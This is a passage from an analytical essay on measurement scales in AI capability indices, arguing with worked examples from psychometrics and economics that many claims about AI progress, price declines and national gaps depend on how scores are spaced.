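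A statement of this form needs a true zero in every ingredient. Apart from an adjustment for legal prohibitions, the industry score is a weighted geometric mean of six ratings, such as how repeatable the work is and how little regulation obstructs AI. The ratio between industries *i* and *j* is therefore

$$\frac{\prod_d s_{d,i}^{\,w_d}}{\prod_d s_{d,j}^{\,w_d}} = \prod_d \left(\frac{s_{d,i}}{s_{d,j}}\right)^{w_d}$$

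where $s_{d,i}$ is industry *i*'s rating on dimension *d* and $w_d$ is the weight of that dimension. Multiplying all the ratings on one dimension by a constant changes nothing, because the constant cancels. Adding a constant does change the ratio.

Barr first converts each rating to a common range by the min-max method, which subtracts the minimum and divides by the difference between the maximum and minimum. The chosen minimum becomes zero. Suppose two industries score 8 and 4. If the range runs from 0 to 10, their scores become 0.8 and 0.4, a ratio of two. If the range starts at 2, because no industry scores lower, they become 0.75 and 0.25, a ratio of three.

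Barr's evidence for the index as a whole concerns only order. Across ten companies, 2021 scores had a rank correlation of 0.818 with the later change in profit margins. A rank correlation, even from a much larger sample, could not support a claim that one score is twice another. Barr's advice to exclude industries that score below 5.0 is safer, because a cut-off depends only on order.

Growth rates have the same weakness. Barr wants the ceiling to rise as AI improves, and cites the rise in the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 43% in 2020 to 93% in 2024. Those two scores give different annual growth rates depending on how growth is calculated.

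| What to count | 2020 | 2024 | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 43% | 93% | +21% |
| Share right after correcting for guesses among four options | 24% | 91% | +39% |
| Share of answers wrong | 57% | 7% | −41% |

In log-odds, the score rises from −0.28 to 2.59, and a percentage growth rate is meaningless because the starting value is negative. All these versions show that AI improved a great deal, but none gives a single correct growth rate for capability.

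Stanford HAI normalises scores differently in its best-known chart, which shows each year's best model as a percentage of human performance. A value of 105% means a model "performs 5% better than the human baseline". On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, people scored 82.6% and OpenAI's o1 scored 78.2%. This puts o1 at 95% of the human level, although it made 25% more mistakes than people did. Because no model can score above 100% on MMMU, none can exceed 121% of the human level, and the chart's line must flatten as models approach that ceiling.

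The OECD's AI Capability Indicators avoid some of these problems by using levels with written descriptions. Each scale runs from level 1 to level 5, and the descriptions establish which level is higher, but not that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 3 to 4. A government could safely plan for what a level 4 system would do. But it would be treating an ordinal scale as an interval one if it assumed that AI would move from level 3 to level 4 as quickly as it had moved from 2 to 3, or if it averaged a 2 in one area with a 4 in another.

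### A price index that depends on spacing

Statistical agencies need to know how prices change for goods of the same quality. If a laptop costs the same as last year's model but is twice as fast, the price of computing has fallen. A quality-adjusted price index is meant to measure that fall.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built such an index for AI models priced by the token (a fragment of text). Zhu linked 21,024 list prices to a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores with a logistic method much like Epoch's. Two approaches gave very different results for January 2025 to July 2026. A matched-model index, which follows the price of each model from month to month, fell by only 0.07 a year in logarithms, or about 7%. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, and the index misses that improvement.

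The other approach, a hedonic index, estimates what a given level of capability costs in each month. Zhu fitted

$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\theta + \delta_t$$

where *p* is a model's price, θ its capability, β the extra log price that goes with one more unit of capability, and $\delta_t$ the price level in month *t* at constant capability. The change in $\delta_t$ from one month to the next is the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average capability. On Zhu's main estimate, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, while their rising capability was worth 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted price therefore fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval: 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%. The whole decline came from the capability scale.

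A linear rescaling would not affect this result. Doubling all capability differences would halve β, so their product would stay the same. A change in relative spacing can affect the result, and Zhu found such a change while checking the benchmarks.

Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones on Zhu's scale. Zhu could test nine of them, and six behaved differently for models released in different years, even at the same overall capability. Training newer models on the test questions would likely produce this pattern, but models from different years also differ in other ways. When Zhu refitted the scale without those six benchmarks, the ranking of 496 models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.998), but the price index changed a great deal.

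Zhu ran the comparison using three ways of handling the uncertainty in each model's capability. The main method draws repeatedly from the range of plausible values. The second moves uncertain estimates towards the average for models that went on sale in the same month, and the third treats every estimate as exact. The table shows the annual fall in log price, with 95% intervals.

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten benchmarks | Without the six | Difference |
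|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from plausible values (main) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Uncertain estimates moved towards the average | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

The 0.51 in the bottom right is a difference between two rates and matches the main estimate by coincidence. Under the last two treatments, removing the suspect benchmarks cuts the estimated fall by more than half. Under the main treatment, the change is smaller and its interval includes zero, so Zhu could not establish that the estimate changed. Zhu does not know which treatment is correct.

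The change came from β. If the estimates are treated as exact, models on sale improved by about one and a half standard deviations on either scale. But one standard deviation of capability went with a price about 2.7 times as high when Zhu used all ten benchmarks, and only 1.6 times as high without the six. The two scales ranked the models in almost the same order but spaced them differently, so the same prices implied a different value for capability. Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings "does not license claims about levels or increments".

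This is the clearest case so far of spacing changing a practical result, because the new spacing came from a reasonable decision about which benchmarks to trust, not from a rescaling invented to make a point. But the list of suspect benchmarks comes from Zhu's own audit, so the exercise shows how much the index depends on those benchmarks, not whether they are faulty.

The direction of the result is more robust than its size. The central estimate fell faster than the matched-model index in all six versions, but the ratio ranged from 4.7 to 12.3. Without the six benchmarks, two of the three intervals include zero. The fall was also uneven. Two months accounted for half of it on the main estimate, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

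Agencies use price indices to separate growth in real output from growth in spending. Suppose that spending on AI services stays flat for a year. If the estimates are taken as exact, a price fall of 0.89 in logs would mean that real output rose by 144%, and a fall of 0.38 would mean that it rose by 46%. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics currently prices software by following matched models, and that some economists have proposed using benchmark scores to adjust for quality. The current method probably misses most of the improvement in AI. Adjusting with benchmark scores would capture more of it, but an official growth figure could then depend on whether an agency trusted six benchmarks.

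### One standard deviation of IQ a year

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in 2025 that AI was gaining roughly one standard deviation of IQ every year, though he made clear that this was an impression and not a scientific measurement. The claim requires an interval scale because it treats each year's gain as the same amount.

IQ has equal steps only by convention. Test makers traditionally rank people's results and then assign numbers so that the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If *p* is the share of people who score lower, then

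$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Modern tests use models like those behind AI indices, but the spacing still comes from an assumption.

An AI that started at an IQ of 100 and gained 15 points a year would overtake 34% of people in the first year, another 14% in the second, and only 2% in the third. Measured by the share of people overtaken, its progress would slow sharply. After a little more than six years, at an IQ of about 195, it would be ahead of everyone alive, and there would be no further ranks to convert into points.

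Rescaling scores doesn't change their ranking, so it is meaningful to report that a model scored higher than 98% of people on a particular test. A separate and probably bigger problem is that the test may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. People who do well on an IQ test tend to do well at many other things, but AI models are much less even. Stanford HAI notes that a Google model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right only half the time.

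### Acceleration and plateaus read off a chart

The 2026 AI Index also describes progress in software engineering and computer use as "rapidly accelerating". Its example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, on which the best model rose from about 60% of the human level in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. Two scores give only one rate of improvement, and showing acceleration requires at least two rates.

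The previous edition's figures for the year before suggest the opposite trend. Stanford HAI reported in that edition that the best score on SWE-bench rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, a gain of 67 percentage points, compared with about 40 the following year. This is not good evidence of a slowdown, because the two editions give different figures for 2024, which shows that they don't measure quite the same thing. But it shows how easily the conclusion can be reversed. The number of unsolved problems fell by a factor of 3.4 in the first year. The factor for the second year could be almost anything, because it depends on how close "close to 100%" is.

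The same report makes a better argument for faster progress: models now take only months to master tests that were meant to last for years. The time from a test's release until a model first passes, say, 90% doesn't depend on the spacing of the scores, but it does depend on how hard the test is. If the test was only slightly too hard for the best models at its release, their successors' quick mastery of it would reveal little about the pace of AI.

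Claims of a plateau also vary in how much they depend on the choice of scale. Stanford HAI finds that Meta's performance on Arena "has flattened since early 2025" and attributes this to a lack of competitive releases. If Meta's best score has not risen at all, it is flat under any monotone rescaling, because equal scores stay equal. A claim that progress is merely slowing can depend on the scale, because rescaling can change the relative sizes of successive gains.

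Claims of exponential growth also need a scale with a true zero. METR's time horizon has one, so its chart can show exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI completes, but not in capability itself.

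## How can results be stated so that they do not depend on the spacing?

Psychologists and economists encountered uneven scales decades before anyone built an AI index. They worked out which findings a rescaling can overturn, and they deal with the problem in four main ways, each with a drawback: report only what depends on order, search over many rescalings and give the range of answers, tie the scale to a real-world outcome, or repeat the analysis on other scales.

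### Differences between differences

Geoffrey Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, examined a common conclusion in memory research. People try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. They do worse after the longer delay in both, but the drop is larger in one. Statisticians call the difference between the drops an interaction, and a researcher would usually report that people forget faster in the condition with the larger drop. Loftus objected that this follows only if equal changes in the chance of recall represent equal changes in memory.

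| | Recall after 5 seconds | Recall after 20 seconds | Drop in percentage points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | 95% | 85% | 10 | 1.21 |
| Condition 2 | 70% | 50% | 20 | 0.85 |

Forgetting is twice as fast in Condition 2 when measured in percentage points, but faster in Condition 1 when measured in log-odds, the quantity that the ECI treats as linear in capability. Loftus drew four curves that might link memory to recall. Two preserved the interaction in his example, one removed it and one reversed it.

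A crossover interaction does not depend on the spacing of the scale. If Condition 1 gave better recall than Condition 2 after 5 seconds but worse recall after 20, no monotone rescaling could remove the interaction, because the order of the conditions would have changed.

The claim that one country is catching up with another in AI has the same structure, with countries in place of conditions and years in place of delays. If both countries' best models improve and neither country overtakes the other, some rescaling will turn a narrowing gap into a widening one.

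With three groups and three dates, order can sometimes reveal more, through a test called double cancellation. Take three developers, P, Q and R, and suppose that on some scale they all progress in parallel, so that each score is a developer's effect plus a year's effect. If R's model from year 2 beats Q's from year 3, and Q's from year 1 beats P's from year 2, then

$$R + Y_2 > Q + Y_3 \quad\text{and}\quad Q + Y_1 > P + Y_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad R + Y_1 > P + Y_3$$

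If P's model from year 3 nevertheless beats R's from year 1, no rescaling of the index can make the three developers' progress parallel. The test uses only the models' ranking, but it doesn't show which developer sped up.

### Searching over rescalings

A well-known finding from earlier research is that the reading gap between Black and white children in American schools is modest when they enter kindergarten and widens sharply by third grade. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang tested how much this finding depends on the scale of the tests. They measured the gap in each grade as the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all scores. For each of two national surveys, they then transformed the scores with a flexible curve (a sixth-degree polynomial), rejected any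 version that changed the order of the scores, and searched for the versions that made the gap grow the least and the most.

| Scale | First survey: kindergarten to third grade | Growth | Second survey: kindergarten to third grade | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Least growth | 0.46 to 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.24 to 0.06 | −0.18 |
| Most growth | 0.11 to 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.05 to 0.63 | 0.58 |
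| Best prediction between tests | 0.47 to 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.24 to 0.19 | −0.05 |

In the second survey, the gap grew enormously or nearly vanished, depending on the scale. Bond and Lang don't think the extreme scales can be dismissed just because they look odd. The scale that shows the gap growing most in the first survey treats most differences among low scores as unimportant. That might be right if all but a few children start kindergarten unable to read.

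For the last row of the table, Bond and Lang looked for the scale on which an early test best predicted another test. In the first survey, this raised the correlation between the kindergarten and third-grade scores from 0.54 to 0.62, and all the growth in the gap came after first grade. In the second survey, the same approach made the gap shrink slightly. So even a sensible rule for choosing a scale can give different answers on different tests.

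They also separated changes in rank from changes in spacing. To hold the spacing fixed, they gave each child the score that a child of the same rank had earned on one reference test. The gap then grew by 0.22 to 0.26 by third grade in the first survey, with almost no growth before the end of first grade. When they instead kept every child's rank fixed and let only the spacing change from test to test, the gap still grew by 0.09 to 0.13.

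The same kind of search would work for AI indices. An analyst would reduce the finding to one number, state which rescalings are admissible, compute the number under each, and report the lowest and highest values. For the acceleration of 2024, the analyst could let each doubling of the time horizon count for up to 10% more or 10% less than the one before. On the trend lines of Ho and colleagues, the slope ratio of 1.96 becomes a range from about 1.3 to 2.9. Progress sped up everywhere in that range, but the ratio varies by a factor of more than two. The analyst should also report how large the change per doubling must be before the conclusion fails, which is about 16% here.

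The drawback is that someone has to choose the limits on rescaling. Bond and Lang set almost none and concluded that their range was too wide to be helpful. A limit of 10% gives a more useful answer, but a reader who thinks 20% is reasonable can reject it. It is best to choose the limits before seeing the results, because otherwise an analyst can pick the widest family of rescalings that still supports the conclusion.

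### Averages, medians and ranks

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, made a similar argument about average happiness. Surveys typically ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. To compare two groups' averages, researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve within each group. But suppose we stretch the scale by replacing each level of happiness *h* with $e^{ch}$. If a group had mean μ and standard deviation σ, its new mean is

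$$\exp\left(c\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2\right)$$

The group with the larger spread gains more from the stretch, because its happiest members move furthest. The two averages are equal when

$$c = \frac{2(\mu_1 - \mu_2)}{\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_1^2}$$

and the ranking reverses beyond that point. If the first group has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the second has 0.9 and 1.1, the reversal comes at *c* ≈ 0.95. (If the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread, a stretch at the unhappy end does the same job.) Only exactly equal spreads rule out a reversal of this kind.

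Whether this matters depends on how strange the new scale is. At the reversal point in the example, average happiness would be at about the 69th percentile. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* (2018) puts average US income at the 74th percentile, so happiness would be less skewed than income.

Bond and Lang re-examined nine prominent findings in that companion paper, and none held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. One was the Easterlin paradox, the observation that people don't become happier as their country grows richer. In the American data, a stretch of about 0.68 at the unhappy end was enough to remove the paradox, but showing a statistically significant rise in happiness with income, at the usual 5% level, took a stretch of 2.25. Casting doubt on a finding by rescaling is much easier than establishing the opposite.

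Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik accept that rescaling can reverse some results in principle, but reply that reversals often require people to use the answer scale in an implausibly uneven way. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much unevenness is reasonable. That seems the right question for AI indices too, though it is harder to answer for them because there are no survey respondents whose use of the scale can be studied.

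Other economists avoid the reversal by comparing medians. In the example above, the two medians are 1.0 and 0.9, and after any stretch they become $e^{c}$ and $e^{0.9c}$, so the first group stays ahead. But with only three possible answers, both medians will often be "pretty happy", and telling them apart once again requires assuming a curve. A median could also stay the same under a policy that made life far worse for the unhappiest tenth of people.

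Andrew Ho, who studies educational testing, has developed measures of the gap between two groups that use the whole ranking. For every possible score, he plots the percentage of one group at or below it against the percentage of the other. The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other, and it stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order.

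Because results stated this way do not depend on the spacing, they can fail to show some real changes, as an example from Bond and Lang shows. A test has four levels, from *a* at the bottom to *d* at the top. Two Black pupils score *a* and *c*, and two white pupils score *b* and *c*. A year later, everyone has moved up one level. In both years, the white pupil scores higher in 62.5% of random pairs of one Black and one white pupil, counting ties as half, so the gap appears unchanged. But if *b* and *c* are almost the same level of skill, the gap between the averages has fallen from 1.15 standard deviations to zero. If instead *a* is close to *b* and *c* is close to *d*, the gap has risen from zero to 1.15.

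For AI, one could report how often an American model outscores a Chinese model released in the same year. Rescaling the index would not change that figure, but a company could shift it by releasing several minor versions of a weak model.

### Tying the scale to an outcome

Researchers can base a scale's spacing on something that people already measure. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that Lang would rather judge a country by indicators such as longevity and suicide than by average happiness. Bond and Lang based the spacing of test scores on the years of education that children eventually complete.

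In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang (2013) began with 3,853 children whose education they could observe after age 22. They replaced each score in each grade with the average years of education that children with that score eventually completed. If children who got 11 questions right completed 10.6 years on average, a score of 11 became 10.6. They could then state the gap between Black and white children in years of predicted education.

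On a test of recognising letters and words, the gap between the groups in predicted years of education grew from 0.20 in kindergarten to 0.60 in third grade. But lucky guesses and bad days add noise to test scores, so stronger and weaker children can get the same score. The predictions then bunch around the average, which makes the gap look too small, especially for the youngest children. Bond and Lang estimated the size of this effect from the children's earlier tests and corrected for it. The corrected gap was 0.64 years in kindergarten and 0.68 in seventh grade, so the apparent growth had come from the noise. In mathematics, the corrected gap went from 1.24 years to 0.89, a fall too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

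This method answers a clear question, but Bond and Lang had to wait about two decades for the outcomes and lost roughly half of their observations on each test. In one case, the interval for the corrected gap spanned ten years of education. The new scores also reflect what happens after the test. A low kindergarten score predicts less education partly because it predicts worse schools, so a constant gap doesn't mean that schools make no difference.

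The outcome also needs meaningful units of its own. When Bond and Lang valued each level of education by the logarithm of the associated earnings, instead of counting every year equally, the gap looked notably larger. In their earlier paper, they had written that choosing between wages and log wages is "essentially a welfare judgment". Converting ECI scores to time horizons leaves a similar choice between minutes and doublings. Tying a scale to an outcome replaces a question about index points with one about hours or money, which is usually easier to discuss but still has to be answered.

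### Repeating the analysis on other indices

The easiest check is to run the same analysis on another index. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) did this in *Frontier Lag*, a study of how far academic research on AI trails the technology. They identified 18,574 papers that test language models, most published between January 2022 and April 2026, and compared the best model each one tested with the best available at the time of testing. Where a paper gave no test date, they usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. They mainly used the ECI but repeated three measurements with Arena ratings and the Artificial Analysis index.

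| Finding | ECI | Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median gap between the tested model and the best available | 10.45 points | 94 points | Above zero |
| Growth of that gap per year | 4.07 points | 29 points | Above zero |
| Median gap between the tested model and a stronger sibling | 12.63 points | 112 points | Zero |

A sibling here is a model from the same family, released within 90 days of the tested one. GPT-4o, for example, is a stronger sibling of GPT-4o mini. Gringras and Salahshoor selected siblings with higher ECI scores, so the gap on the ECI had to be positive. Only the other two scales could test the finding. It held on Arena but failed on Artificial Analysis, where the median gap was zero. Gringras and Salahshoor don't know why, but mention coarse scores and several models sharing one entry as possible reasons.

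The sibling finding also depends heavily on one release date. Nearly two-thirds of the pairs compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's release by one day, to the date OpenAI gives, lowers the median gap on the ECI from 12.63 to 8.54 points, a sensitivity that no choice of scale would have revealed.

The finding that papers test outdated models does not depend on equal units. Of the 12,668 papers in that analysis, 10,341 (82%) used a model that scored below the best available one, and this count stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. The finding that the gap has grown does depend on equal units, but agreement among three indices makes it more credible. A separate survey of medical papers that Gringras and Salahshoor cite also supports it, because it found that the time from a model's release to a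 paper's publication had lengthened too.

Agreement between indices is weaker evidence when they share assumptions. The ECI and Arena, for example, both use the logistic curve, and their scores have a correlation of 0.93 across the 53 models that both cover. The other indices also cover fewer models, so Gringras and Salahshoor could use only 64% of their papers with Arena and 55% with Artificial Analysis. Disagreement between two indices may come from different rankings or different samples rather than from spacing.

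### Two sentences rewritten

An invented but typical forecast might read: "AI will become 14 points more capable next year, as much progress as it made this year." The scores support something narrower:

> If the ECI continues along the straight line it has followed since September 2024, next December's best model will score about 14 points higher than this December's. If this year's best model scores 50% on a test as steep as WeirdML, next year's should score about 75%.

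The new version predicts benchmark results instead of equating two amounts of capability. The index is built to make such predictions, and anyone can check this one in a year.

An invented policy brief might say: "China's best AI is only 3 percent behind America's, so export controls on chips are not working." A defensible version would be:

> On CAISI's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier.

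The restated result leaves out the conclusion about export controls, because the scores don't show how large the lag would have been without the controls. It also leaves out the percentage, because percentages require a scale with a true zero.

These weaker statements are enough for many purposes. Someone choosing between two models needs only their order, and so does an official asking whether an open model has caught up with one that its developer held back as too dangerous. But a decision that depends on how much a gap matters needs a claim based on some quantity outside the index.

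Stating results in human time suits decisions about work. A ministry planning for job losses may need to know when AI will complete projects that take a skilled person a month, and it can't work that out from a 14-point rise in an index. Finding out requires paying people to do such projects. Having three people do each of fifty tasks, at 167 hours per person per task, would take about 25,000 hours and cost $2.5 million at $100 an hour. The answer would still apply only to the kinds of work in the sample.

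For export controls, a capability gap is naturally stated as how much more compute a Chinese developer would need to close it without changing its methods. Closing a gap of 0.39 units on Ho and colleagues' scale could take 7 to 25 times as much compute, depending on which Llama family is used as the guide. A range that wide may still be useful, since halving a developer's compute has a very different effect from cutting it by 95%.

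Money is the obvious unit for economic questions. An investor can compare what customers pay for two models. But revenue also reflects marketing, price wars and rules about who may buy from whom, so one model can bring in twice as much revenue as another without doing twice as much useful work.

Counts of incidents, such as successful attacks on company networks, make sense for decisions about safety because they are close to what a government wants to prevent. But the counts also depend on how many people use a model, how well others defend themselves and how many victims come forward, and they are available only after the damage is done. Simulated attacks give an earlier warning, but they must be repeated many times to estimate the success rate precisely. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%.
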